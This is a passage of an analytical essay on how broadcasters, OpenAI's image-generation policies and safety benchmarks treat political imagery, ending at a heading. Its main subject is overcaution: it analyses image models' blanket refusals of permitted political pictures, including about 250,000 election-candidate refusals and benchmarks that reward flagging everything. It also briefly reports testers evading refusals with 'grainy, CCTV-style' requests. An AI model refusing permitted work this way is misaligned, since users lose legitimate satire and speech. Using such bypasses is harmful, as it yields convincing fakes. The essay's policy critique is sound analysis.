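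During elections, British broadcasters must give parties and independent candidates due weight based on past and current support, so an established party can get more coverage than a new one. They must stop discussing election issues when the polls open. American stations, by contrast, must treat a fringe candidate and a front-runner alike once either has used the station.

Ofcom judges programmes after broadcast, and broadcasters can challenge its decisions in court. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two decisions against GB News over programmes presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then an MP. Ofcom had treated parts of the programmes as news, which politicians may not normally present. The judge held that Ofcom had misread its own code, which distinguishes news programmes from current affairs programmes.

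Parliament has banned paid political adverts from television since commercial broadcasting began in the 1950s, and the 2003 Act defines "political" broadly. The ban covers any advert from a body whose aims are wholly or mainly political, whatever the advert contains. It also covers any advert directed towards a political end, which includes changing the law in any country, influencing a government's decisions and influencing public opinion on an issue that is controversial in Britain. Parties receive free broadcasts instead, and government departments may still run public service announcements.

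In 2018 the supermarket chain Iceland tried to use a Greenpeace cartoon about an orangutan and palm oil as its Christmas advert. Clearcast, a company owned by broadcasters that checks adverts before transmission, would not approve it because of the link to Greenpeace. The cartoon showed no politician, party or ballot. The law's definition of political advertising is far wider than most people's idea of politics, but it was public and Greenpeace could read it.

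### Three bans before the Strasbourg court

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society".

In *VgT v. Switzerland* (2001), an animal protection group had made a television advert in reply to the meat industry's, showing pigs in cramped pens and urging people to eat less meat. The company that sold advertising time refused it as political, and the Swiss courts upheld the refusal. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of the right to freedom of expression. Switzerland had defended its ban on political advertising as a way to stop wealthy groups from buying influence, but VgT was not wealthy, and the meat industry could advertise freely because its message counted as commercial. The judges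 also doubted that the ban met a pressing need, since it did not cover other media.

*TV Vest v. Norway* (2008) arose after the Norwegian authorities fined a local station 35,000 kroner for running short election adverts for the Pensioners Party in the county of Rogaland. Norway argued that its ban on televised political adverts protected small parties from rich ones. But television news had hardly mentioned the Pensioners Party, so paid adverts were its only way to reach viewers on television. The European Court of Human Rights thought the party belonged to the group the ban was supposed to help, and unanimously found a violation of freedom of expression.

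The British ban survived by nine votes to eight in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), even though those two rulings had made it seem likely to fall. Animal Defenders International, a small organisation with a message much like VgT's, had made an advert that showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared adverts refused it in 2005 because the group's aims were mainly political.

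In earlier cases the judges had asked mainly whether the government needed to silence the particular advertiser. The majority now asked whether Parliament could reasonably choose a general rule, knowing that it would catch some harmless groups. They held that the stronger the reasons for the rule, the less its effect in one case matters. Britain argued that a case-by-case system would encourage rich interests to set up friendly-looking campaign groups, and that officials would have to decide which causes deserved airtime.

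The majority gave considerable weight to how carefully Britain had examined the ban. Ministers had told Parliament that, because of *VgT*, they could not promise that the ban was compatible with the Convention. Parliamentary committees and the Electoral Commission examined the alternatives, Parliament passed the ban without a dissenting vote, and the British courts then reviewed it in detail. The majority also noted that parties had free broadcasts and that Animal Defenders could still use newspapers, the internet and discussion programmes.

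The eight dissenters had a point when they questioned why nearly the same ban should violate the Convention in Switzerland but not in Britain. A careful debate can show that lawmakers took an objection seriously, but it doesn't help the advertiser whom the rule silences. The difference in access to viewers explains the Norwegian result fairly well, but it explains the Swiss one less well because VgT could also have bought newspaper adverts.

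### How much carries over to image generators

The scarcity argument does not apply to image generators, which use no public frequencies and do not prevent competitors from operating. The FCC's equal-time rule does not even cover cable channels. A handful of developers might dominate the market as the three networks once did, but *Tornillo* suggests that American courts would not impose a duty of balance because of market concentration alone. No such case has tested whether courts would treat an image generator as an editor, because it refuses some prompts, or as a tool like a paintbrush, because it carries out others.

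The argument from mass audiences applies only partly to image generators. A broadcaster sends one programme to millions of people, whereas an image generator gives one picture to one user, and other people see it only if somebody posts it. The platform can then see the caption, which the developer could not. OpenAI's rules have a very wide reach because they cover 4 billion images a week, but the rules affect what people can make more than what any audience sees.

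The Strasbourg court's concern about money may even count against blocking campaign material in generative models. Television adverts are expensive, so a ban restrains the rich more than the poor, but a generated poster costs almost nothing. If a developer blocks campaign material, a large party can hire a designer, and the Rogaland pensioners probably cannot.

Black's argument in *WDAY* applies best to generative models. Like a broadcaster, a developer must make difficult judgments quickly, fears blame for what it allows, and can rarely correct a wrongful refusal before polling day. Congress addressed this problem in broadcasting by forbidding stations to censor candidates, and the Supreme Court added immunity from libel suits. Developers have no comparable duty to serve candidates and no settled immunity for the pictures their models make, so they risk little by being cautious.

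A developer could voluntarily adopt a version of the equal opportunities rule, under which a product that will draw one candidate at a lectern must also draw the rival there. Outsiders could test that with a few dozen prompts. But the developer could also comply by refusing to draw either candidate, just as a talk show can comply by inviting none.

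## OpenAI's "political" category, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, OpenAI banned political content from its image generator outright. By 2025, it was listing political speech among the beneficial uses it hoped to make possible. OpenAI writes these rules itself and can change them at any time, whereas the equal-time rule for American broadcasters is set by statute, and broadcasters can challenge the regulator in court.

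### Politicians, ballot boxes and protests

OpenAI released DALL·E 2, its second image generator, in beta in July 2022. The company said on the model's introductory page, *DALL·E 2*, that its content policy did not allow "violent, adult, or political content". OpenAI also took technical measures to stop the model from producing photorealistic faces of real people, including public figures.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Content_policy_violation in DALL-E 3 API for peaceful prompt*, one user quotes the definition of "political" to another. It covers "politicians, ballot-boxes, protests" and any other "content that may be used to influence the political process or to campaign". Anyone can apply the three examples by looking at a picture, but the catch-all depends on what somebody might do with the picture later, and almost any picture, even one of a pothole, could be used in a campaign.

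Read literally, the definition barred a drawing of a ballot box for a lesson on voting and a picture of suffragettes marching. Britain's ban on political advertising is also broad, but it depends on who the advertiser is or what the advert is for. OpenAI's wording covered any picture that might serve a political purpose, whatever the user intended. The definition was short and public, though, and researchers later used it to label test images.

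It is unclear when the definition lapsed. OpenAI merged its content policy into a single set of usage policies in February 2023, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). None of the changelog's entries, which go back to 2021, mentions elections, campaigning or pictures of politicians.

In 2024, users still had to guess why their prompts were refused. The forum thread began when a developer's prompt about libertarianism failed shortly before the American election. The developer got only an error message that the prompt might contain text the safety system did not allow, and suspected the word "Libertarianism" or the coming vote. Another user blamed the rules on real people and pasted in the 2022 definition, but neither could check. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* describes the same problem with a refused prompt about environmental degradation, which might have counted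 as political, deceptive, violent or harassing.

### Strangers in place of politicians

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI relied on removing public figures' names from prompts, with refusals and a check on the finished image as backup. In its simplest test, OpenAI wrote 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures. It found them in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's.

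Users who asked DALL·E for a politician sometimes got a stranger instead. When the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, asked for several well-known American politicians, it received neither a refusal nor a warning. According to the project's *Generative Image AI*, DALL·E returned images of people who supposedly had the politicians' core characteristics. It showed Donald Trump as a vigorous middle-aged man, Joe Biden as a tired older man, and Barack and Michelle Obama as white.

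The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT replaced each name with a description and the image model filled in whatever the description left out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) later reported that when prompts like "a doctor" didn't mention race, DALL·E 3 drew a white person 90% of the time. Nelson Mandela's rewritten prompt had kept the word "black", so the result depended a good deal on which details ChatGPT kept. "Vigorous" and "tired" were also close to what each man's supporters and opponents were saying about them, so a safeguard against political misuse had added some political commentary that the user hadn't requested.

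In January 2024 OpenAI (2024) endorsed a Senate bill to ban the distribution of deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. ChatGPT was much stricter than the bill, refusing to make pictures of candidates even if they would deceive no one and the user did not mean to publish them.

After the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before election day, as quoted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). The company presented the refusals as part of its work against deceptive and harmful uses.

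OpenAI's disclosure was one rounded total in a blog post, unlike the broadcasters' public files. The total shows that the filter blocked many requests, but not how many were attempts to deceive, because OpenAI released no sample of the prompts. Someone who tried ten wordings of the same joke may well have been counted ten times. OpenAI also didn't split the total by candidate, which would have been the easiest way to check that the filter treated both tickets alike.

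OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of influence operations aimed at the American election going viral through its tools, Euronews reported. The safeguards may have worked, or few people may have been using ChatGPT for that purpose, in which case most of the 250,000 refusals prevented nothing.

### Joanne Jang's case for an opt-out list

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with a generator built into its GPT-4o model and ended its block on pictures of adult public figures, including politicians. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and erotic, hateful or violent material that broke its other rules. Public figures who did not want to appear could opt out. OpenAI wrote that this allowed for "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". In *Introducing 4o image generation*, the programmer Simon Willison called the policy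 much more permissive than DALL·E's.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's model behaviour team and is credited on DALL·E 2, explained the change on a personal blog. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. Jang argued that AI lab staff should not be the arbiters of what people may create, since every launch turns up good uses that the staff never imagined. In Jang's view, broad restrictions feel safe and are easy to write, but they mean that everyday pleasures such as memes have to be justified against hypothetical disasters, and nobody counts the jokes and ideas that never appear because a company feared the worst.

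Jang wanted the rule on public figures to apply equally to everyone. OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it created an opt-out list and let people decide for themselves. Jang expected some readers to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and thought this unfair to the research that had made filters precise enough to allow a more permissive policy.

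Jang's argument about unseen losses is a good one, because the press reports on fakes that fool people but not on cartoons that users gave up on. The rejections before the 2024 election are a fair example of such losses, although some of those requests were surely attempts to deceive.

It is harder to accept that OpenAI's staff had stopped being arbiters. Someone had to choose what happens to people who never contact the company, and lab employees chose it. Under an opt-out rule, silence counts as permission. Under an opt-in rule, it counts as refusal. Since most people will never fill in a form, the default settles nearly every case. A president has staff who can find the form, while a candidate for a county board may not know it exists. (The model is also less likely to know the county candidate's face, which gives obscure people some protection, at least until somebody uploads a photograph.)

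An opt-out list also lets public figures block satire of themselves, because a politician who joins it is protected from caricature as well as from forged arrest photographs. O'Connor's film examiners had cut scenes that might lower the public's opinion of prominent people, and the list gives prominent people a similar power over images of themselves. OpenAI could have limited opt-outs to photorealistic pictures, which would still have allowed cartoons, but it announced no such limit.

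Even with the opt-out list, OpenAI still has to judge who matters. Jang said the list was open to anyone the models can depict, but the system card and OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) describe it as open to public figures. If a small-town mayor fills in the form, OpenAI must decide whether the mayor qualifies. Neither document explains how OpenAI checks requests, and neither names anyone who has opted out, so a user whose picture of a senator fails cannot tell whether the senator objected.

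The same policy page forbids users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. So a user needed a senator's consent to upload a photograph of the senator and add a clown's nose, but could type the senator's name and ask for a picture with a clown's nose without it. The two requests could produce almost the same picture.

The technology site BGR raised the opposite objection, that it was troubling for OpenAI to let ChatGPT make deepfakes so easily. An opt-out does little for someone who learns of the problem only after a fake is circulating. I think this is the best argument for a different default for photorealistic pictures, though it is much weaker for cartoons.

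### What OpenAI measured about needless refusals

Jang's argument depends on the harm of refusing too much, which OpenAI tried to measure in the 4o system card. The company scored the generator on whether it avoided producing images that broke the rules and whether it avoided refusing requests that the rules allowed.

| 4o image generation | Avoided unsafe images | Avoided needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
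| Outside testers' prompts, filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside testers' prompts, filters plus chat model refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use, filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use, filters plus chat model refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised safety by 1.6 percentage points and needless refusals by 8.5 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the unsafe images this prevented were, which the averages don't show. The results on realistic prompts are more encouraging, with needless refusals at only 0.7%. At that rate, the filter in the invented example from the first section would block about 69 of its 9,800 legitimate political requests instead of 1,470.

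But political requests may not fare as well as ordinary ones. OpenAI broke its results down for erotic content, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, and for instructions for illicit activities, but gave no separate figures for politics. In the violent, abusive or hateful group, needless refusals of testers' prompts reached 20.5% once the chat model could refuse, so the average covers large differences between subjects.

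### Sora and the opposite default

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a more realistic video generator, in 2025 with a rule that let celebrities opt out. After users made many inappropriate videos, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a switch to opt-in. MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI issued new policies in response to concerns from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies.

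Videos of historical political figures were part of the trouble. In one clip, Martin Luther King Jr. tells a petrol station clerk about a dream that slushy drinks will one day be free, then runs off with one. In another, he wrestles Malcolm X. OpenAI stopped users from generating videos of King within weeks of the Sora app's launch, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prohibiting Sora Users From Generating Videos of Martin Luther King*. Dead people cannot opt out, so Jang's solution of letting the depicted person decide could not work for historical figures.

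By March 2026, OpenAI's rule for video was nearly the reverse of its rule for still images. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures unless they had joined through its "characters" feature. People who joined chose who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission at any time, and could turn on a setting that limited embarrassing situations. Under such a rule, users can satirize a senator only if the senator agrees, and the senator can limit how embarrassing the satire is.

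OpenAI justified tighter rules for Sora by its greater realism and the addition of motion and sound. The distinction is reasonable, since a moving, talking forgery probably persuades more people than a still one, but it also shows how much discretion the company had kept. Within a year, the staff who declined to be arbiters in March 2025 were treating a politician's silence as consent in one product and as refusal in another. Studios and unions, which were organised enough to put pressure on the company, got the video rule changed. People who might have made political cartoons with Sora had no trade body to complain for them. OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026.

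### An undefined row in a table

In the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, and Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI warned that a more realistic model could make deepfakes more persuasive, including "political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery" showing real people or events. It added that such images broke its usage policies. "Such images" probably means convincing fakes, because the usage policies contain no general rule against political imagery. But the wording could also be read as a return to the 2022 ban on political pictures, so developers trying to comply would have to guess which meaning OpenAI intended.

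For Images 2.0, OpenAI published only overall results, with no figures for politics. For Images 2.5, it reported results by category, including one labelled "Political" that it did not define. It compared the two models in that release, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| "Political" prompts | Safe image produced | Unsafe image blocked | Unsafe image shown | Images shown, if there were 282 prompts |
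|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1 |
| Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% | 2 |
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% | 3 |

OpenAI did not give the number of prompts in the row, but the percentages limit what it could be. One unsafe image rounds to 0.35% only with 282 to 289 prompts, two round to 0.71% only with 280 to 283, and three round to 1.06% only with 282 to 284. That leaves 282 and 283, but 283 prompts can't produce the percentages in both of the other Sunburst columns. The smallest test set that fits the whole row is therefore 282 prompts. The next size that fits is 564, with two, four and six unsafe images.

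Sunburst looks three times as safe as Images 2.0 on political prompts because of a difference of perhaps two pictures. OpenAI noted that the differences in unsafe images shown were not statistically significant in any category. With one failure against three, the p-value from its test would be at least 0.5, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Sunburst's true failure rate on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

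Comparing figures from different cards is even riskier. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reported 27 undetected unsafe images out of 3,112, or 0.87%, but in the Images 2.5 card the figure for the same product is 1.64%. A reader who compared the older figure for Images 2.0 with the newer card's 1.09% for Sunburst would conclude that safety had got worse, although the two figures in the newer card indicate an improvement.

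OpenAI has since added a card for Images 2.6, which its *Deployment safety* describes as covering safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Supporting any claim about progress from 2.0 to 2.6 would require testing all the models on the same prompts with the same grading.

In the 2.5 results, "Political" had the lowest share of blocked images of any category for all three models. OpenAI's system blocked an unsafe image on 9.2% of the political prompts given to Sunburst and 89.1% of the sexual ones, although OpenAI had written both sets to provoke violations. The model may turn political requests into harmless pictures, or the grader may count only a narrow range of images as political violations. Without a definition of the category, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

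The test prompts were all adversarial, with no ordinary requests such as a cartoon of a minister or a drawing of a polling station, so the results don't measure overblocking. A filter that refused every political request would have scored 0% for unsafe images shown, the best possible result.

OpenAI tests for needless political refusals in text. Its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court, describes an evaluation with about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, each phrased five ways. A language model grades the answers for several kinds of bias, including refusing without good reason. Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 card contains a matching test for pictures. OpenAI could adapt the method fairly easily by requesting the same cartoon of politicians from different parties and counting the refusals.

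### From political pictures to political campaigning

OpenAI's current usage policies, which took effect on November 20, 2026, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. A separate clause forbids using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The policies do not ban pictures of politicians, ballot boxes or protests.

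OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains the campaigning clause. The clause covers "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure in words, sound or pictures, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal memos, planning, data analysis, summaries of polling and drafts of speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it for mass emails, robocalls, personalised adverts, public chatbots or messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a human reviews each message first. The rule applies to every user, including people with no connection to a campaign. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

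Unlike the 2022 rule, this one concerns what people do with the product, whatever their pictures show. It allows a protest scene for a textbook but forbids sending a thousand cheerful pictures of a candidate with a dog to a thousand different groups of voters. The change fits the political worry better, since mass persuasion depends on volume and targeting. The new rule is also harder to enforce with a filter, because a request for a poster looks the same whether it is the user's only request or the first of ten thousand. The company therefore has to watch accounts over time. OpenAI describes monitoring of this kind in the Brazilian plan, where it looks for patterns that a single exchange would not reveal.

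Whether a use is prohibited depends largely on the word "scaled", which OpenAI does not quantify. On its help page, OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. A volunteer who makes one poster and prints 500 copies has arguably done neither. Yet OpenAI's examples of prohibited uses include creating "posts", with no number specified.

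OpenAI has had a separate rule for images about voting since October 20, 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections. When a user requests an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, ChatGPT produces a cartoonish illustration instead of a realistic one. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that this reduces the risk of people mistaking an imagined scene for evidence while leaving room for social commentary. In 2023, outside testers of DALL·E 3 had found that asking for a grainy, CCTV-style picture could get round refusals and make a fake more believable, and the new rule removes the realism that made this technique useful.

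I find this the most sensible of OpenAI's political rules because it targets deception rather than political subject matter. But it leaves a gap for cartoons. A cartoon with the wrong polling date can keep people at home as effectively as a photograph, and OpenAI relies on its general ban on election interference to cover that. The phrase "may discourage voting" is nearly as loose as the 2022 catch-all. A realistic picture of a long queue outside a polling station may discourage voting even if it illustrates a fair news story.

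The table applies the 2022 definition and the late 2026 rules to some of the requests discussed so far. It shows what the published wording implies, but the filters may behave differently.

| Request | 2022 definition | Published rules, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a president eating burgers | Barred: politician | No clause against it |
| Realistic picture of the president under arrest | Barred: politician | Barred if used without consent in a way that could pass as authentic |
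| Protest crowd for a textbook | Barred: protest | No clause against it |
| Realistic picture of ballots in a skip | Barred: may influence the political process | Drawn as a cartoon |
| One poster for a council candidate | Barred: campaigning | Unclear: depends on "scaled" |
| Thousands of posters tailored to different voters | Barred: campaigning | Barred |

In its advertising policy, OpenAI still uses "political" in something like its old, broad sense. The policy, which the Brazilian plan quotes, bars adverts for or against political actors, elections, public policies or controversial social issues, and gives taxes, climate policy and immigration enforcement as examples. This is about as broad as the British law applied to the orangutan advert. OpenAI has therefore published one detailed definition for advertisers and another for campaigners, but none for the "political" row in its safety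 table.

### Appealing a refusal

Under OpenAI's usage policies, users can appeal enforcement they think is mistaken. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the enforcement actions the company may take, including restricting an account, issuing a warning and stopping someone from sharing content, but the list doesn't include refusing to generate an image. OpenAI "may" give a user its reasons and "may" reassess the decision after an appeal by email or through customer support. Another version of the page offers an appeals form, with extra routes for some decisions in Britain, Australia and Brazil.

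The Brazilian plan offers users slightly more on paper. In a passage on sexual content, harassment and unauthorised likenesses, OpenAI counts refusing a specific request among its enforcement measures and says users can contest such measures through documented processes "where available" (in Portuguese, "quando disponíveis"). This does not establish that anyone has successfully appealed a refused cartoon. In the forum thread *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user pasted an assistant's reply that OpenAI had no formal appeal process through its API, the interface that developers use. That is weak evidence, since an automated assistant can be wrong about its own company's procedures.

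People who want a picture *removed* have more channels, at least in Brazil. According to OpenAI's guidance for the 2026 elections there, government authorities can use a dedicated portal, and candidates and parties can use a reporting form. In the plan, the company commits to answering the electoral court by the court's deadline. The public copy has "RESTRITO" in the boxes for how quickly OpenAI handles complaints from parties and whether it gives them priority, and those answers appear only in the confidential version.

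OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" but do not define it. This is another obstacle for outsiders who want to check how evenly OpenAI applies its political rules, because sending the generator the same request about two rival candidates a few dozen times might count as such testing.

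## How research benchmarks came to label political images unsafe

OpenAI wrote its 2022 definition of political content for one product and later dropped it, but researchers had already begun copying it into benchmarks, the fixed sets of prompts or images they use to test models and filters. Engineers want their filters to score well on these benchmarks, and some train filters directly on the labels, so the definition could end up in products whose makers have never read OpenAI's policy.

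### Fifty political pictures

*Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how often image generators produce unsafe pictures. Yiting Qu of CISPA, a German security research centre, led the study. Qu's team generated images from harmful prompts, used software to group the ones that looked alike, and named the groups by hand. They ended up with five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political.

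Working from pictures instead of copying a company's policy is less neutral than it sounds, because people who write abusive prompts often write about politicians. Politicians will therefore turn up in the results whether or not there is anything wrong with a picture of one. The study's political images show politicians and protests, two of the three examples in OpenAI's definition, and the study gives no separate reason for listing political images alongside gore and hate symbols. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later counted the study among those that had used OpenAI's taxonomy, so the policy probably influenced the categories anyway.

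Three members of the research team labelled 800 generated images, 50 of them political, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier uses CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and adds a small scorer for each category. The scorer for political images was trained with only those 50 political examples. Researchers used the classifier to estimate the "cleanliness" of large public image collections such as LAION-400M, which developers use to train image generators. A news photograph of a protest march can therefore lower a collection's estimated cleanliness.

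### How flags and cartoons joined the definition

UnsafeBench, a much larger collection, takes its eleven categories of unsafe image directly from OpenAI's DALL·E content policy. It cites an archived copy dated April 6, 2022, and reprints the policy's wording, including the sentence about politicians, ballot boxes and protests.

To get more search terms, the team also asked Vicuna-33b, an open-weight language model, for ten examples of each category. For political images, Vicuna listed elections, campaigns, voting, rallies, posters, graffiti, memes, slogans, flags and cartoons. OpenAI's sentence had named none of these, although its catch-all about influencing the political process could cover most of them. Vicuna's list seems to be the first explicit mention of political cartoons as unsafe in this line of research.

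The team used 158 search terms to collect real-world images from LAION-5B, a huge index of pictures on the web, and AI-generated ones from Lexica, a public gallery. Two of the authors then labelled each image as safe, unsafe or unusable. When they disagreed, a third author voted and the majority decided. In a second round, the annotators assigned each unsafe image to a category.

The annotators labelled 487 of the 831 usable images in the political group unsafe, compared with 406 for violence and 160 for hate. Only the sexual and shocking categories had more unsafe images. The other 344 political images counted as safe. Some were presumably search results that had little to do with politics, but the annotators must also have decided which flags and rallies were safe, and the paper does not explain how.

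The researchers measured how often the annotators agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It is defined as

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ the rate expected by chance. UnsafeBench scored 0.47, which the researchers call moderate. If individual votes were spread across the three labels like the final ones, chance alone would produce agreement about 37% of the time, and the annotators actually agreed about 66% of the time. For roughly a third of the images, then, two people who had read the same definition and worked on the same project disagreed.

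That figure covers all eleven categories, and the paper gives no separate figure for politics. Agreement on political images may well have been lower, since nudity is easier to recognise than "content that may be used to influence the political process". The researchers did the labelling themselves because crowdworkers might miss obscure hate symbols and to limit how many people saw disturbing pictures. Those reasons make sense for neo-Nazi tattoos but not for election posters, for which a larger and more politically varied group of annotators would have been easy to justify.

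Qu and colleagues noted that OpenAI had revised its policy in January 2024, but said the latest version still covered the main unsafe categories. This was only partly right for politics, because OpenAI's written rules had shifted in focus towards campaigning.

### A test that rewards flagging everything

UnsafeBench rates filters by their F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images a filter catches with the share of its flagged images that are actually unsafe. A perfect filter scores 1. The table shows the scores on political images for the five systems that covered that category. The last row, calculated from the group sizes, shows what a filter would score if it called every image unsafe.

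| F1 score on political images | Real-world | AI-generated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.116 | 0.340 | 0.266 |
| Q16 | 0.271 | 0.597 | 0.482 |
| Classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* | 0.209 | 0.744 | 0.600 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.444 | 0.785 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4V | 0.605 | 0.909 | 0.780 |
| Flag every image | 0.586 | 0.861 | 0.739 |

On political images, only GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, did better than flagging everything, and only slightly. The researchers list politics among the categories in which GPT-4V was exceptionally effective, but more than half of the political images are labelled "unsafe", so a high score is easy to get. GPT-4V scored lower on hateful images, at 0.423, but flagging everything would have scored just 0.278 there, so it was arguably better at recognising hate than politics.

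LLaVA, an open-weight model that can answer questions about pictures, scored 0.266, which means it flagged at most about a quarter of the political images that the annotators had called unsafe. LLaVA may have missed unsafe images, or most of these images may not register as unsafe for an ordinary model with no special training in OpenAI's old rules.

The researchers had anticipated this kind of disagreement. They gave the general-purpose models three different instructions and took a majority vote. The first asked whether the image was safe, the second supplied the category's definition, and the third told the model, "Forget about your definition of unsafe images". Across all categories, GPT-4V scored 0.61 with the first instruction, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can apply a given rule, but it doesn't test whether the rule is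 good.

### Later definitions

Other research groups kept the political category but changed what it covered. *Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that screens both prompts and finished pictures for open-source image generators. It defines political sensitivity as images involving geopolitical entities, such as America, or organisations, such as the EU, because these "may inadvertently provoke political controversies". Public figures belong to a separate category based on consent and privacy. PromptGuard (2025), a defence for image generators, makes "Political" one of only four unsafe categories.

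*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test prompts, draws on the usage policies of seven developers and platforms: OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft, Meta, Google, and the makers of Stable Diffusion and FLUX. It classifies risks partly by whom they harm. Pornography and violence offend users, copyright infringement exposes companies to lawsuits, and politically sensitive content "provokes public controversy". Its political category, divided into figures and metaphors, counts both satire of leaders and their official portraits as risks.

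Using seven policies instead of OpenAI's alone keeps one company's wording from deciding what counts as unsafe. But developers attach conditions to their rules, such as whether a picture could pass as real or whether the person consented, and researchers can easily lose these conditions when they turn a policy into a category of prompts. A benchmark that treats an official portrait as risky no longer ties risk to deception. Its test for politics is close to that of the British film censors, who rejected *Battleship Potemkin* because it might cause controversy.

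Later papers also kept the 2022 wording almost unchanged. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used it for a dataset that appeared about seven months after OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users generate images of politicians. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) defined political content as anything that "may influence political processes or campaigns". Its examples are elections, political campaigns, voting, protests, posters, memes, slogans and flags. Seven of those eight are on Vicuna's list, in the same order. The examples for hate and self-harm also closely match Vicuna's, so the taxonomy almost certainly comes from UnsafeBench, directly or through another paper.

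| Work | What counts as political | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests and anything that may influence politics, with flags and cartoons among the examples | OpenAI's 2022 policy and a language model |
| Cai and colleagues | Images involving countries or political organisations | The researchers' own list |
| Zhang and colleagues | Political figures and metaphors, including satire and official portraits | Seven usage policies |
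| Xu and colleagues | Nearly the same as OpenAI's 2022 wording | OpenAI's 2022 policy |
| *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* | Anything that may influence political processes or campaigns, with voting and flags among the examples | Probably UnsafeBench |

These groups define "political" differently, so they would not flag the same pictures. Ethical-Lens treats a drawing of the European Parliament building as sensitive, while T2I-RiskyPrompt has no category that clearly covers it. T2I-RiskyPrompt treats a respectful portrait of a president as a political risk, while Ethical-Lens treats it as a question of consent. If a developer reported that its filter catches 90% of political images, readers would need to know whose definition the developer had used before they could interpret the figure.

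The researchers print their definitions, but OpenAI doesn't define the "Political" row in its system card. Qu and colleagues share UnsafeBench only on request and for research. This is a sensible precaution for the sexual and violent pictures, but it keeps the public from seeing which 487 political pictures the team considered unsafe. The paper also doesn't sort them by party or country, so readers can't check whether the annotators treated one side's posters more harshly.

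### Lists without politics

Researchers could choose whether to include politics. I2P, an early set of test prompts by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, used seven of the eleven categories in the same OpenAI policy and left politics out. Zhang and colleagues criticize most existing datasets for overlooking political sensitivity and present its inclusion as an advance.

LlavaGuard, a widely used dataset and filter, has nine categories of unsafe image, including hate, violence, nudity, weapons and animal cruelty. None concerns politics. Xu and colleagues' first dataset has almost the same categories as LlavaGuard, with "Political" added at the end. But their second, which they collected and labelled by hand to be more comprehensive and challenging, has fifteen categories, including alcohol and identity cards, and no political one.

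The commercial services that Qu and colleagues describe were even narrower. Google's image-checking service screened for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, and Microsoft's screened for adult and racy content. The filter built into Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, compared each picture with 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", none of them political. Academic lists were therefore stricter about political images than the products they were meant to improve.

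Benchmarks probably label political images unsafe partly because researchers have to show that a new dataset offers something earlier ones lack, and an extra category is easy to count. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of datasets includes a column for the number of categories, where their 14 is the highest. Removing "Political" because it catches harmless pictures would shorten the list and make the benchmark worse on that measure.

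### The case for a political category

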